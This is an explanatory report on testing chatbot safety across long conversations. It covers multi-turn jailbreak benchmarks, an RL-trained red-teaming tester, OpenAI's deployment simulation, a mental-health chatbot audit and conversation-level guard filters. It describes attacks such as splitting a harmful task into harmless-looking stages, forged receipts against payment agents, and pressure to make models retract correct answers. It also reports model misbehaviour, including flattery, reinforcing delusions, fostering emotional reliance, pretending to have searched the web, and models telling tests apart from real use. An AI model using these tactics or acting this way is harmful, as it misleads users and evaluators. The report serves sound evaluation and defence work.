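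Conversations can also succeed more often overall because of a single trick. *APort Vault* (2026) tests whether attackers can get AI agents to make unauthorised payments. At three of its difficulty levels, conversations succeeded 130 times in about 36,000 attempts, while single messages succeeded 10 times in about 38,000. But 112 of the 130 successes were in one category, forged receipts. Without that category, conversations succeeded 18 times and single messages 9 times. A developer who read only the combined figures might try to fix long conversations in general when the more urgent problem was how the agent checked receipts.

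### Changing only the history

A better test of whether context matters keeps the final message the same and changes what came before it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on multi-turn attacks in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*. Compliance fell when they shuffled the earlier parts of the conversation, cut some of them or inserted a refusal. The number of attempts cannot explain these results, and since the shuffled version contained the same material, the order itself made a difference.

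However, Li and colleagues had built the original conversations to succeed, so almost any change might have made them less effective. More history did not always increase compliance, since keeping the last two parts produced less of it than keeping only the last one. Their software also controlled which replies stayed in the history, which a person using an ordinary chat window usually cannot do.

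*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to ordinary use. It uses 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 people who had reported psychological harm. Each model received a conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote one reply. The judge scored that reply, which was not added to the later conversation. Every model therefore received the same user messages and had one attempt at each.

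Moore and colleagues then added earlier messages from the same conversations. With 350 more messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. They also estimated the effect of 100 more messages after allowing for how often the chatbot had already shown the same behaviour:

- behaviour such as expressing romantic affection rose by about 6 percentage points
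- support for delusions rose by about 4 points
- discouragement of harm fell by about 4 points
- flattery and help with harmful acts showed no clear change

This is the best evidence that a long history can weaken a chatbot's responses even without extra attempts. But only long conversations had 350 earlier messages to add, while the baseline may also have included shorter ones, so part of the 11-point rise could come from a different mix of users and conversations. The judge's ratings matched those of human annotators only 77.9% of the time.

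DelusionEval also shows how much selecting conversations that went badly can raise the measured failure rate. In the original transcripts, most of which came from GPT-4o, 86.2% of the scored replies showed delusion-linked behaviour. When Moore and colleagues ran GPT-4o again on the same user messages, the figure was 50.3%. They had expected a fall because they had deliberately chosen harmful conversations, and a collection of successful attacks has the same bias.

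Long conversations don't always make chatbots less careful. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models refused more unsafe requests as the conversation went on. In *ALTSTEER* (2026), an internal signal associated with refusal appeared for 93.0% of harmful requests sent with no earlier exchange and 89.5% of those sent after one harmless exchange on a related topic. What the history contains probably matters more than its length. Hundreds of messages in which the chatbot has acted as a devoted companion may have a large effect, even though one polite question may have almost none.

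### When failures occur

If the conversation history had no effect, the risk of failure at each turn would stay level, or fall as the conversations most prone to failure dropped out, as may have happened in CogSafe. A rise late in the conversation therefore suggests that the history has some effect, unless the tester's later messages are more effective in themselves.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) tested models on a harmless task that required them to keep waiting instead of eating. GPT-4o-mini's risk of failure stayed low and nearly flat. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B failed mostly in the first two or three simulated minutes. Llama 3.1 8B also failed early, but its risk rose again between minutes 14 and 19. The late rise is consistent with a real change during the conversation, though a waiting task may be a poor guide to safety.

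*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) also found that the risk of inconsistent answers varied during conversations. The risk was higher with sudden changes of subject and lower with gradual drift. This is nearly the opposite of what gradual escalation would predict, but the two findings can both be true, because a chatbot that answers consistently as the subject drifts may still give in to slowly escalating requests.

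### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

Researchers could separate the effects of extra attempts, learning and context by giving the same tester the same goals in four conditions. The success rates in this table are invented.

| Procedure | Success rate (%) | Reason for the increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| One message | 5 | |
| Ten prepared messages, each in a new conversation | 40 | Extra attempts |
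| Ten messages in new conversations, each written after reading the last reply | 50 | Learning from replies |
| Ten turns in one conversation, written in the same way | 65 | History available to the chatbot |

A reader who compared only the top and bottom rows would attribute 60 points to conversation, when the history accounts for 15. The researchers would have to choose the goals before knowing which ones were likely to fail, and measure the judges' errors in each condition. They would also have to let the judge combine the ten replies from separate conversations. Otherwise, a tester who split a forbidden request into ten parts would get credit for the assembled answer only in the last condition.

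One of Li and colleagues' experiments resembles the comparison between the last two rows. Their full method succeeded on 94% of goals against a small Llama 3 model. When they removed the conversation history and sent repeated single messages instead, the success rate fell by 25.5%. The history therefore made a difference on that model, but the attack still succeeded on about 70% of goals without it, whether the 25.5% means percentage points or a proportion of the original rate.

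### How much harm a conversation adds

In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) ask how much a chatbot adds to what a malicious user could do alone. Their benchmark, HarmAmp, has 432 malicious scenarios and 446 benign ones. Each malicious scenario must require substantial help from the chatbot, aim at a usable product such as a document or program, and divide naturally into at least three stages.

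They tested 132 of the malicious scenarios in two ways. In the single-message version, the user stated the whole harmful aim at once. In the conversation, a simulated user worked through the stages and responded to the chatbot's replies. The malicious plans in HarmAmp have 4.2 steps on average. The third column of the table shows what four independent attempts at the single message would achieve if every scenario were equally difficult.

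| Target model | Single message (%) | Four independent attempts, calculated (%) | Conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.85 | 34.0 | 86.36 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.76 | 3.0 | 42.42 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.00 | 0.0 | 14.39 |

Repeating the same request a few times is unlikely to close these gaps. But the wording changed along with the format. A message that states the whole aim is easy to recognise as harmful, while a request for one stage may look ordinary. The result is strong evidence that dividing up a harmful task works, but it does not show that the stages have to be in one conversation, since a user might get the same answers by asking for each stage in a separate conversation. Guo and colleagues also selected or rewrote the scenarios to suit several turns, so the gaps would probably be smaller for harmful requests in general.

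The benchmark's harm score is the percentage of conversations in which the guard model WildGuard classifies a reply as harmful. Despite the benchmark's name, the score does not measure how much harm a reply adds, so a reply that repeats something from a library book counts as much as one that saves a novice months of work.

To measure amplification, researchers would need to compare what people can accomplish with and without the conversation. Suppose a group completes 20% of a task using a search engine, 30% with one chatbot reply and 70% after a conversation. The chatbot has added 50 percentage points, 40 of them from continuing past the first reply. Guo and colleagues suggest studies with human participants of varying skill, which could provide this evidence. GAO's estimate that chatbots reduced weeks or months of planning to hours is a rough version of the same measurement.

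### Harms that no single message can contain

An attacker can condense a conversation into a single prompt when the harm lies in a piece of text, because the text is dangerous however the user obtained it. This doesn't work for dependence or reinforced delusion, because those harms lie in the repetition and in how the person's life changes rather than in any single answer.

A tester can put the whole conversation history into one prompt, as DelusionEval effectively does, and score the next reply. But the history is still part of the test, and it has to be taken from a real conversation or invented.

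The user's situation also changes the meaning of a reply. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) divides the development of a delusion into phases for testing. At turns 4 to 6, the user starts to express delusional ideas and look for confirmation. By turns 7 to 9, the user holds the beliefs firmly, is withdrawing from other people, and confides only in the chatbot. "You can always talk to me" might be a kind reply at turn 1 and a harmful one at turn 9. A single-message test cannot represent such a change, though real delusions may not develop in this order and certainly don't develop in nine turns.

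Extra attempts make a comparison between attack methods unfair, but they are part of the actual risk for someone who talks to a chatbot every day. If each reply had a 0.1% chance of being bad, regardless of the conversation history, a person who received 1,000 replies would have a 63% chance of getting at least one bad reply (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

Measuring this kind of harm requires a record of what happens to the user. *AI Psychosis* (2026) proposes a DelusionScore to track the user's own language from turn to turn, which measures the harm more directly than scoring the chatbot's replies. In the simulated conversations, however, GPT-5 plays the users by imitating their writing style, so a rising score shows how one language model responds to another. With real people, researchers would still need a comparison group, because someone whose delusions were already getting worse might score higher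 over time whatever the chatbot said.

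## Which failures does each approach find, and which does it miss?

Coverage, the share of a chatbot's possible failures that a method can detect, depends on what people count. A test set about 20 kinds of harm covers more kinds than one about five. A tester who holds many different conversations about a single harm covers more of the possible sequences of messages and replies. A company that checks one in a thousand of its users' conversations covers 0.1% of its real traffic. A method can have high coverage by one measure and low coverage by the other two.

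### Too many paths to test

Suppose a user has ten possible messages to choose from at each turn, and the conversation lasts eight turns. Even if the chatbot always gives the same reply to the same history, there are 100 million (10⁸) possible conversations. A tester who tries 10,000 of them has covered 0.01%, and one more turn would multiply the total by ten.

Testing is less hopeless than this suggests, because users take some paths more often than others. If 1,000 paths account for 60% of conversations, a tester who knows those paths can cover that 60% with 1,000 test conversations. This would give little protection against an attacker, who can choose an unusual path.

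A filter on a live service can check every conversation, but it detects only the patterns in its rules, examples or training data. A test can reveal a pattern nobody had thought of, but only if that pattern turns up in the sample. Suppose a chatbot insults users in 1 conversation in 10,000 and encourages them to skip meals in 1 in 200. Over a million conversations, a filter trained on insults might catch 90 of the 100 insults and none of the 5,000 cases of bad advice. A test of 500 representative conversations has a 92% chance of including the bad advice at least once, but only a 5% chance of including an insult.

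### EMBER's three families of test

Researchers at Google DeepMind and Stanford compared several ways of writing test conversations in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, from December 2025. They sort the methods into three families by how the tester uses the target model:

- **Prior knowledge only.** People or a language model write the test cases without using the target's replies. Static test sets belong here.
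- **Offline interaction.** The tester learns from the target's replies to messages that somebody else wrote. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on 140,000 real conversations for this purpose.
- **Online interaction.** The tester sends its own messages to the target and learns from the replies. The researchers' version is called EMBER.

EMBER trains the same small Qwen model by reinforcement learning. For each conversation, it writes 32 alternative messages, sends them to the target and scores the results. It then subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one message in a group of four scores 1 and the others score 0, the successful message gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58. Training makes messages like the successful one more likely and messages like the others less likely.

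The researchers used three tasks. In the pressure task, with 73 factual questions, the tester tries to make the chatbot retract a correct answer. In the memory task, with 20 conversations, the chatbot fails if it ignores a preference the user mentioned earlier, such as a dietary restriction. In the jailbreak task, the tester tries to draw out 574 harmful texts. The table gives success rates in per cent for static cases and for EMBER when it wrote one or two turns. The jailbreak task had no static set.

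| Target model | Pressure: static | Pressure: one turn | Pressure: two turns | Memory: static | Memory: one turn | Memory: two turns | Jailbreak: one turn | Jailbreak: two turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 0.3 7B | 20.6 | 58.0 | 35.6 | 40.0 | 16.2 | 25.0 | 65.2 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 46.1 | 51.6 | 40.0 | 18.7 | 22.2 | 59.5 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0 | 51.6 | 42.0 | 35.0 | 15.3 | 20.0 | 74.3 | 33.2 |
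| Qwen3 14B | 0.0 | 35.2 | 43.8 | 5.0 | 10.8 | 13.2 | 96.0 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.4 | 18.3 | 20.6 | 5.0 | 11.8 | 16.2 | 89.1 | 28.3 |

The paper's main finding is that online methods averaged 45%, 19% and 77% on the three tasks, while static cases found few or no failures. On the pressure task, this fairly describes the four newer models. Static cases produced one failure across all four, while EMBER made every model fail often on the same opening questions. But EMBER had some advantages: it used thousands of queries per model, it trained on the questions it was later scored on, and its training rewarded it for getting the chatbot to write an admission such as "I made a mistake", which is the kind of phrase the researchers then searched for to count failures.

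On the memory task, the static cases did better than EMBER on three of the five models, and averaged 25% against EMBER's 19%. With only 20 cases, each is worth five percentage points, so this is weak evidence that static cases are better, but it contradicts the claim that they find almost nothing.

The headline averages also match the table only if the better of the one-turn and two-turn results is used for each model. On the jailbreak task, the two-turn tester alone averaged 35%, rather than the headline 77%. Writing two turns gave a lower success rate than writing one in 6 of the 15 comparisons, and on Qwen3 14B the rate fell from 96% to 30%. The researchers suggest that more turns make it harder to credit the right message during training. They also say that the extra turn always found some new failures, so it can cover more paths even when the success rate falls.

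A high success rate can also come from finding one fault many times. On the pressure task, every message from the one-turn tester followed a single pattern for each target model. It bluntly demanded that Llama admit an error, and it just gave Mistral a different answer. The static cases were more varied, and their three most common patterns made up 37%, 31% and 17% of the set. Testers trained on different single examples settled on different patterns, so a developer who wants variety could train several. The offline method also produced more varied messages, but it found no failures on the memory task.

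### Static test sets get old

The pressure questions came from a test set released in February 2024, and within a year new models had almost stopped failing it. EMBER's results show that the models still gave in to pressure, but in response to different messages. A developer who saw only the test set scores might miss these failures.

Scripted conversations can also find fewer failures as models improve. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) ran two scripted attempts to get self-harm information, of 9 and 11 turns, 100 times each on several OpenAI models. At least 98.9% of the replies were safe in every case. On an older set of plainly unsafe requests, all 4,000 replies from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were safe. But some static sets still find many failures. On a set from 2025, general-purpose models gave harmful answers to 54% of the prompts about eating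 disorders.

An old set also remains useful for checking whether a new model has become worse. OpenAI reports in its July system card for GPT-5.6 that recent models scored too well on its standard tests, so it replaced them with harder ones. On the harder set, the share of acceptable replies to requests for gory content fell from 80.0% for GPT-5.5 to 70.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 58.5% for Luna. OpenAI found this decline because it had kept the questions the same.

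### Deployment simulation: replaying real conversations

A developer can avoid inventing test cases by using the conversations people have already had. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described how OpenAI does this:

1. The software picks user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations and keeps everything that came before each one.
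2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit looks for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on OpenAI's list.
4. A grading model counts each known kind. Its rate is the forecast for the new model.
5. After the release, the researchers measure real traffic in the same way and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 turns. "Calculator hacking" means that the model uses the web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had done a search.

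| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's forecast for violent wrongdoing was exactly right. It also predicted a slight fall in emotional reliance, but the rate rose to two and a half times its earlier level. That is a serious error for anyone worried about harm from long conversations.

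Across all 20 categories, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. They were more useful when behaviour changed a lot. Over three releases, rates in OpenAI's categories of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while OpenAI's tests with deliberately difficult prompts predicted 7. A developer could reasonably use the method to look for large changes, but shouldn't trust the exact rates.

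The simulation, like EUDAIMONIA's test on real conversations, regenerates only the last reply, so the new model responds to a history written with an older model. If the new model flatters users a little more at every turn, the simulation includes only one of those replies and misses how they would build up in real use. The grading model also labels only the last reply, so it can miss harm in the conversation as a whole.

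The effect of using an older model's conversation histories can be partly measured. Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on histories from GPT-5.2 and on its own histories, and the resulting rates differed by a factor of about 2.5 at most. The largest errors came from technical differences between the simulation and the live service. In early experiments, simulating more turns brought no meaningful improvement. However, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, and an older model's histories might be a worse substitute when the newer model responds very differently.

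For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast 8.6 harassing replies per 100,000 turns. It expected forbidden sexual content to rise from GPT-5.5's 0.05% of turns to 0.07%, and bad replies about mental health to fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. In OpenAI's August tests with simulated users, 1.9% of Sol's replies about mental health broke the policy, roughly 100 times the forecast for ordinary traffic. OpenAI may have graded the tests and the forecast differently, but a gap of that size is unsurprising, since only a minority of people talk to ChatGPT about a crisis, as every simulated user did.

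Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder for a model to recognise, which OpenAI gives as one reason for the method. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests, 5.1% of those from simulated traffic and 5.4% of those from real traffic.

Outside researchers can try the same method on public conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations and found that the resulting rates were typically within a factor of three of those in real ChatGPT traffic. But about 67% of these conversations had two user messages or fewer, so they provide very little evidence about long ones.

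For 11 models from several companies, the WildChat ranking agreed with published results from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, on 53 of 55 pairs of models. This is surprising because Petri searches for severe misbehaviour in invented situations, while WildChat consists mostly of short everyday requests. One possible explanation is that everyday faults predict severe ones. Sheahan and Carroll also consider whether common faults such as overcompliance determine much of Petri's overall score, which would make a good Petri ranking weaker evidence about rare and severe failures than it appears. They don't know which explanation is right.

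### An audit of 20,000 conversations with Ash

Stamatis and colleagues also examined real conversations with Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. Four of the six authors, including Stamatis, work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The company therefore had an interest in a good result, although the researchers are fairly open about what their filter missed.

The chatbot Ash has two safeguards against suicide and self-injury. Its developers trained it to give users crisis resources, such as a helpline number. A separate classifier checks the user's messages and displays a banner with similar information. For the audit, a language model judged each conversation four times. Two psychologists then read each conversation in which the model found possible risk but the classifier had not.

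| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge found possible risk | 576 | 224 |
| Classifier had found it too | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Psychologists confirmed risk | 45 | 35 |
| Chatbot had given crisis resources | 42 | 35 |
| User got no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The classifier missed 80 conversations with confirmed risk, and the chatbot itself gave crisis resources in 77 of them. The classifier caught at most 85% of the risky conversations that the judge had found (456 of 536, if all 456 detections were correct). A filter alone would have left many users without help. The three remaining cases all concerned self-injury, not suicide. In one, the only sign was a pair of initials in the user's last message.

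One user had explained to the chatbot Ash a private code in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and levels of danger. When the user later mentioned only the shapes and colours, the classifier did not flag them, but Ash recognised the code and gave crisis resources. No list of dangerous phrases could have included this code, because the user had made it up.

Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.015% (3 in 20,000) and contrast it with failure rates of up to 11% for Ash in their static tests of suicide and self-harm. This comparison is too generous to Ash because most of the 20,000 conversations involved no risk and so could not produce a failure. Among the 536 conversations that the judge found risky, the rate was at least 0.6% (3 failures). The static tests also used the chatbot without its classifier and counted different things as failures, such as answering a dangerous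 question directly.

The audit reports its estimate as a lower bound, because nobody read the conversations that the judge had passed. For December, the psychologists received a conversation only if the judge had flagged it in at least three of its four runs, compared with one of four for September. The improvement from three failures to none may therefore be partly due to a less thorough search. The audit covered neither false alarms nor delusions, so it can't show how often the banner appeared needlessly or whether Ash would have done better than ChatGPT did with Allan Brooks.

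### The rule of three

A chatbot that shows no failures in a test may still fail in other conversations. If it fails in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n conversations without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence (the "rule of three").

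If a test of 300 representative conversations finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%, because at that rate the chance of seeing no failures is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A service with a million conversations a day could therefore still have up to 10,000 failures a day. To lower the limit to 1 in 100,000, a tester would need 300,000 representative conversations without a failure.

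The rule is well established in medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, dates the rule's first discussion in medical journals to 1975 and notes that regulators require it for side effects that did not appear in a drug's trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking, for any report of zero events, how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

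Both questions apply to chatbots. If a judge catches only half of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after 300 conversations in which it finds none is about 2%, not 1%. If psychologists in the Ash audit had read 300 random conversations from the 19,200 that the judge had passed and found no risk, up to 1% of the 19,200, or 192 conversations, might still have contained some. A harm such as dependence takes months to develop, so the right unit is a person, and 300 conversations with 10 people count as 10 observations at most.

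OpenAI used a stricter standard when it searched GPT-5.4's real traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably detect a new fault only if it appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 samples. They therefore claimed only that no new fault was likely to occur in more than about 0.003% of cases. The rule of three would have given a limit of 0.0004%. They also note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

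### Why adversarial samples are different

The rule of three works only if the tested conversations are a fair sample of the ones the tester wants to know about. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's conversations are jailbreak attempts, all of which it resists, and it gives harmful reassurance in 2% of the rest. A tester who tries 300 jailbreaks will find no failures. The rule would then put the overall failure rate at no more than 1%, when it is 1.98%.

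A chatbot that resists attackers can still be too agreeable with a vulnerable user, so its failure rate in an adversarial test is not a safe upper limit on its failure rate in ordinary use, even if the test is harder.

Failures in an adversarial test don't show how often a model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI gives this warning about its difficult test sets in the September system card for GPT-6 Astra, and adds that finding no failures in some of its tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

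If a tester makes 300 independent adversarial attempts at randomly chosen goals and all of them fail, the tester's success rate on such goals is probably below 1% per attempt, though a more skilled attacker could succeed more often.

Testers can also sample rare situations more heavily and still estimate how often failures occur in real traffic. Suppose conversations about suicide make up 0.1% of traffic, and a tester finds 10 failures in a random sample of 100 of them. Failures in these conversations then make up about 0.01% of all traffic (0.1% × 10%). Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for rare and serious failures. The estimate requires knowing how common each group of conversations is, which nobody knows for the conversations an adaptive attacker invents.

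### Comparing the methods by type of harm

The table gives rough judgements of how well each method detects seven types of failure. E marks a judgement based mainly on evidence from studies, and R marks one based mainly on reasoning. Of the 35 judgements, 15 are based on reasoning alone. The filters here judge one message or turn at a time. Traffic audits include reviews of real conversations and deployment simulation.

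The evidence is thinnest for harms that nobody has listed. For these harms, the rating for traffic audits rests on one case, in which Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released. For dependence and delusion, every method with supporting evidence has large gaps. Simulated conversations are short, static sets replay someone else's conversation history, and OpenAI's simulation missed the rise in emotional reliance.

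| Type of failure | Filters | Static test sets | Adversarial dialogue | Simulated users | Traffic audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful message or reply | Good for listed harms (E) | Good until the set ages (E) | Good (E) | Partial (R) | Good if common (E) |
| Harm that nobody listed | Poor (E) | Poor (R) | Partial (R) | Partial (R) | Good if common (E) |
| Forbidden task in harmless parts | Poor (R) | Poor with single messages (E) | Good (E) | Poor (R) | Poor (R) |
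| Giving in to pressure | Partial (E) | Poor on newer models (E) | Good (E) | Good (E) | Partial (R) |
| Overlooked signs of self-harm | Partial (E) | Partial (E) | Poor (R) | Good (E) | Good (E) |
| Dependence or reinforced delusion | Poor (R) | Partial (E) | Poor (R) | Partial (E) | Partial (E) |
| Severe failure, rarer than one in a million | Partial (R) | Poor (R) | Good with enough effort (E) | Poor (R) | Poor (R) |

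## Can a filter be built that follows the whole conversation?

Several filters already do this, and the best catch over 90% of attacks on their own test sets. They are much less reliable on kinds of conversation missing from their training data. Nearly all the evidence concerns users who want something forbidden rather than users who are coming to harm. The designs differ mainly in how much of the conversation they use.

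### Flagging a conversation on any single hit

The simplest design scores each turn separately and flags the conversation if any turn reaches the threshold. False alarms therefore add up over a conversation. If its errors are independent, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages also flags about 18% of harmless 20-message conversations.

*Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (Hassan, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compares this design with one that joins all the turns into a single text. Its filter, BAGEL, averages the scores of up to nine small classifiers, each trained on a different collection of single malicious prompts. The paper tests BAGEL and some existing filters on 2,400 conversations, about half of them harmful.

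| Filter | Text scored at once | Attacks missed (%) | Harmless conversations flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL, five classifiers | One turn | 5.4 | 89.4 |
| BAGEL, five classifiers | Whole conversation | 10.6 | 74.8 |
| BAGEL, nine classifiers | One turn | 18.0 | 59.7 |
| BAGEL, nine classifiers | Whole conversation | 15.5 | 50.8 |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | One turn | 70.9 | 23.9 |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | Whole conversation | 88.6 | 6.2 |
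| ShieldGemma | One turn | 77.5 | 19.6 |
| ShieldGemma | Whole conversation | 83.5 | 10.0 |

With five classifiers, BAGEL's F1 score was 0.660 for whole conversations and 0.648 turn by turn. Neither was much better than the score of about 0.65 that a filter would get by flagging everything. With all nine classifiers, scoring the whole conversation reduced both missed attacks and false alarms. For OpenAI's service, it increased missed attacks and reduced false alarms by the same 17.7 percentage points, so there was no overall improvement.

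BAGEL's classifiers also accept at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the software truncated longer conversations. The results are therefore weak evidence about filters that can process a whole transcript.

### Giving a guard model the full transcript

Guard models accept much longer texts, but the extra text can make them worse. In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) tested a small version of Llama Guard 3 with and without the earlier turns. They set its threshold so that it wrongly stopped 5% of harmless conversations, then counted the attacks in which the user still received a forbidden reply. In half of the tests, they instructed the target model to be unusually compliant.

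| Source of the attacks | Target model | Attacks that succeeded without history (%) | Attacks that succeeded with history (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Ordinary | 22.6 | 60.6 |
| Gemini | Compliant | 47.6 | 73.1 |
| GPT | Ordinary | 22.1 | 42.8 |
| GPT | Compliant | 28.4 | 59.1 |
| Human testers | Ordinary | 40.7 | 37.2 |
| Human testers | Compliant | 68.5 | 69.7 |

With the conversation history included, the guard model performed much worse on machine-written attacks and about the same on human ones. Perhaps it classified the whole text as harmless because the first several turns were. A developer who passes the full transcript to an existing guard model should check that this helps.

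### Keeping a running score

A third design summarises the conversation in a few numbers and updates them at every turn. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, the paper that defined risk accumulation, proposes three signals:

- **Topic drift.** The software turns the user's opening request and a summary of the current conversation into embeddings. The signal is half of one minus the cosine of the angle between them.
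- **Accumulated information.** The software lists the people, organisations and places that the chatbot has given facts about. Each fact has a weight, from 0.05 if it is public to 0.35 if it is restricted. For each person, the software multiplies the total weight of the disclosed facts by the square of the share of that person's profile that is now complete. It then divides by the maximum possible weight.
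- **Weakening refusals.** The software fits a straight line to recent replies, counting each as a refusal or not. A falling line gives a signal above 0.5, and a flat one gives exactly 0.5.

The default score is 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × accumulated information + 0.20 × weakening refusals, and the software issues a warning when the score reaches 0.45.

In the case of the manager who used eight harmless-looking questions to find out who wrote an anonymous survey comment, suppose the writer's profile has six facts, each with a weight of 0.20, so the maximum is 1.20. After three facts, the disclosed weight is 0.60 and the profile is half complete, so the information signal is 0.60 × 0.5² ÷ 1.20 = 0.125. The chatbot never refuses, so the third signal stays at 0.5. The drift values are invented.

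| Turn | Facts disclosed | Drift | Accumulated information | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.037 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.296 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.579 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.05 | 1.000 | 0.57 |

At turn 7, for example, the score is 0.35 × 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.579 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.38. The warning comes at turn 8, by which time the manager already has the last fact. The paper also suggests a separate warning when the information signal alone reaches 0.20, which would happen at turn 6. If the manager had asked each question about a different comment, that signal would have stayed at 0.005, so it can distinguish the two conversations, which the sum of the turn scores could not do.

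Drift is highest at turn 5, even though the manager's question there, about a holiday notice, is the most innocent after the first. Real tests show the same problem. Researchers usually compare such scores by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random harmful conversation scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 for guessing). The weighted sum scored 0.598 on 240 synthetic conversations. On a set with human-written attacks, it scored 0.063, so it nearly always ranked the harmless conversation as more dangerous. Drift can be higher in harmless conversations because people often change the subject in normal chat, while an attacker may stick to one.

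The refusal signal was also poor. The software detected refusals by keyword, and its labels agreed with Llama Guard 3's on only 11.5% of 200 turns.

### Learning from the sequence of turns

Developers can train a model on labelled conversations instead of choosing the weights by hand. CRA-Net, from the same paper, is a tiny neural network with about 52,000 adjustable numbers. At each turn it receives the three signals and five other measurements, such as the length of the reply and the score from a single-turn filter. It combines these with a memory of the earlier turns to update its estimate of how likely the conversation is to be harmful.

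CRA-Net scored 0.993 on the first synthetic test. Its score fell to 0.829 when the researchers had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the conversation templates, then retrained and retested the model. Much of the first result therefore came from recognising stock phrases. A variant called CRA-Net DA, whose training discouraged it from learning features specific to one type of attack, scored 0.919 on both versions of the test.

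The researchers then tested detectors on 750 human-written attacks and 222 ordinary ChatGPT conversations, all with three user turns. CRA-Net scored 0.919 despite having been trained only on synthetic conversations. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695, down from 0.996 on synthetic conversations, and Qwen3Guard, an open guard model given full transcripts, scored 0.997. Good results on synthetic data are a poor guide to how a filter will perform on human attacks.

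There are three reasons to be cautious about these figures. The attacks came from one collection and the harmless conversations from another, so a detector could score well by recognising differences in style. The paper also reports that Qwen3Guard would flag every harmless conversation at a threshold that caught 90% of the attacks, which is mathematically impossible with a score of 0.997. Finally, a detector that ranks conversations well can still miss most attacks if its threshold is badly set. At the threshold chosen on synthetic data, CRA-Net caught only 20.7% of the human attacks.

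In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) at the security company Zscaler trained a much larger detector on the text itself. The detector works in two stages because comparing every token with every other takes a lot of computation. A conversation of 24 messages with 256 tokens each has 6,144 tokens, which makes 37.7 million pairs. Processing each message separately reduces this to 1.6 million. The first stage does this and summarizes each message as a list of numbers. The second stage compares the summaries and can go back to individual words in any message.

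The test set had 14,038 conversations, 5,856 of them attacks. The detector reached an F1 score of 0.94. The table compares it with simpler versions of itself and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

| Detector | Attacks caught (%) | Harmless conversations flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 92.1 | 2.8 |
| Compares summaries but cannot go back to words | 90.8 | 5.1 |
| Goes back to words but cannot compare summaries | 78.3 | 3.0 |
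| Averages the summaries | 75.6 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3 | 5.8 |

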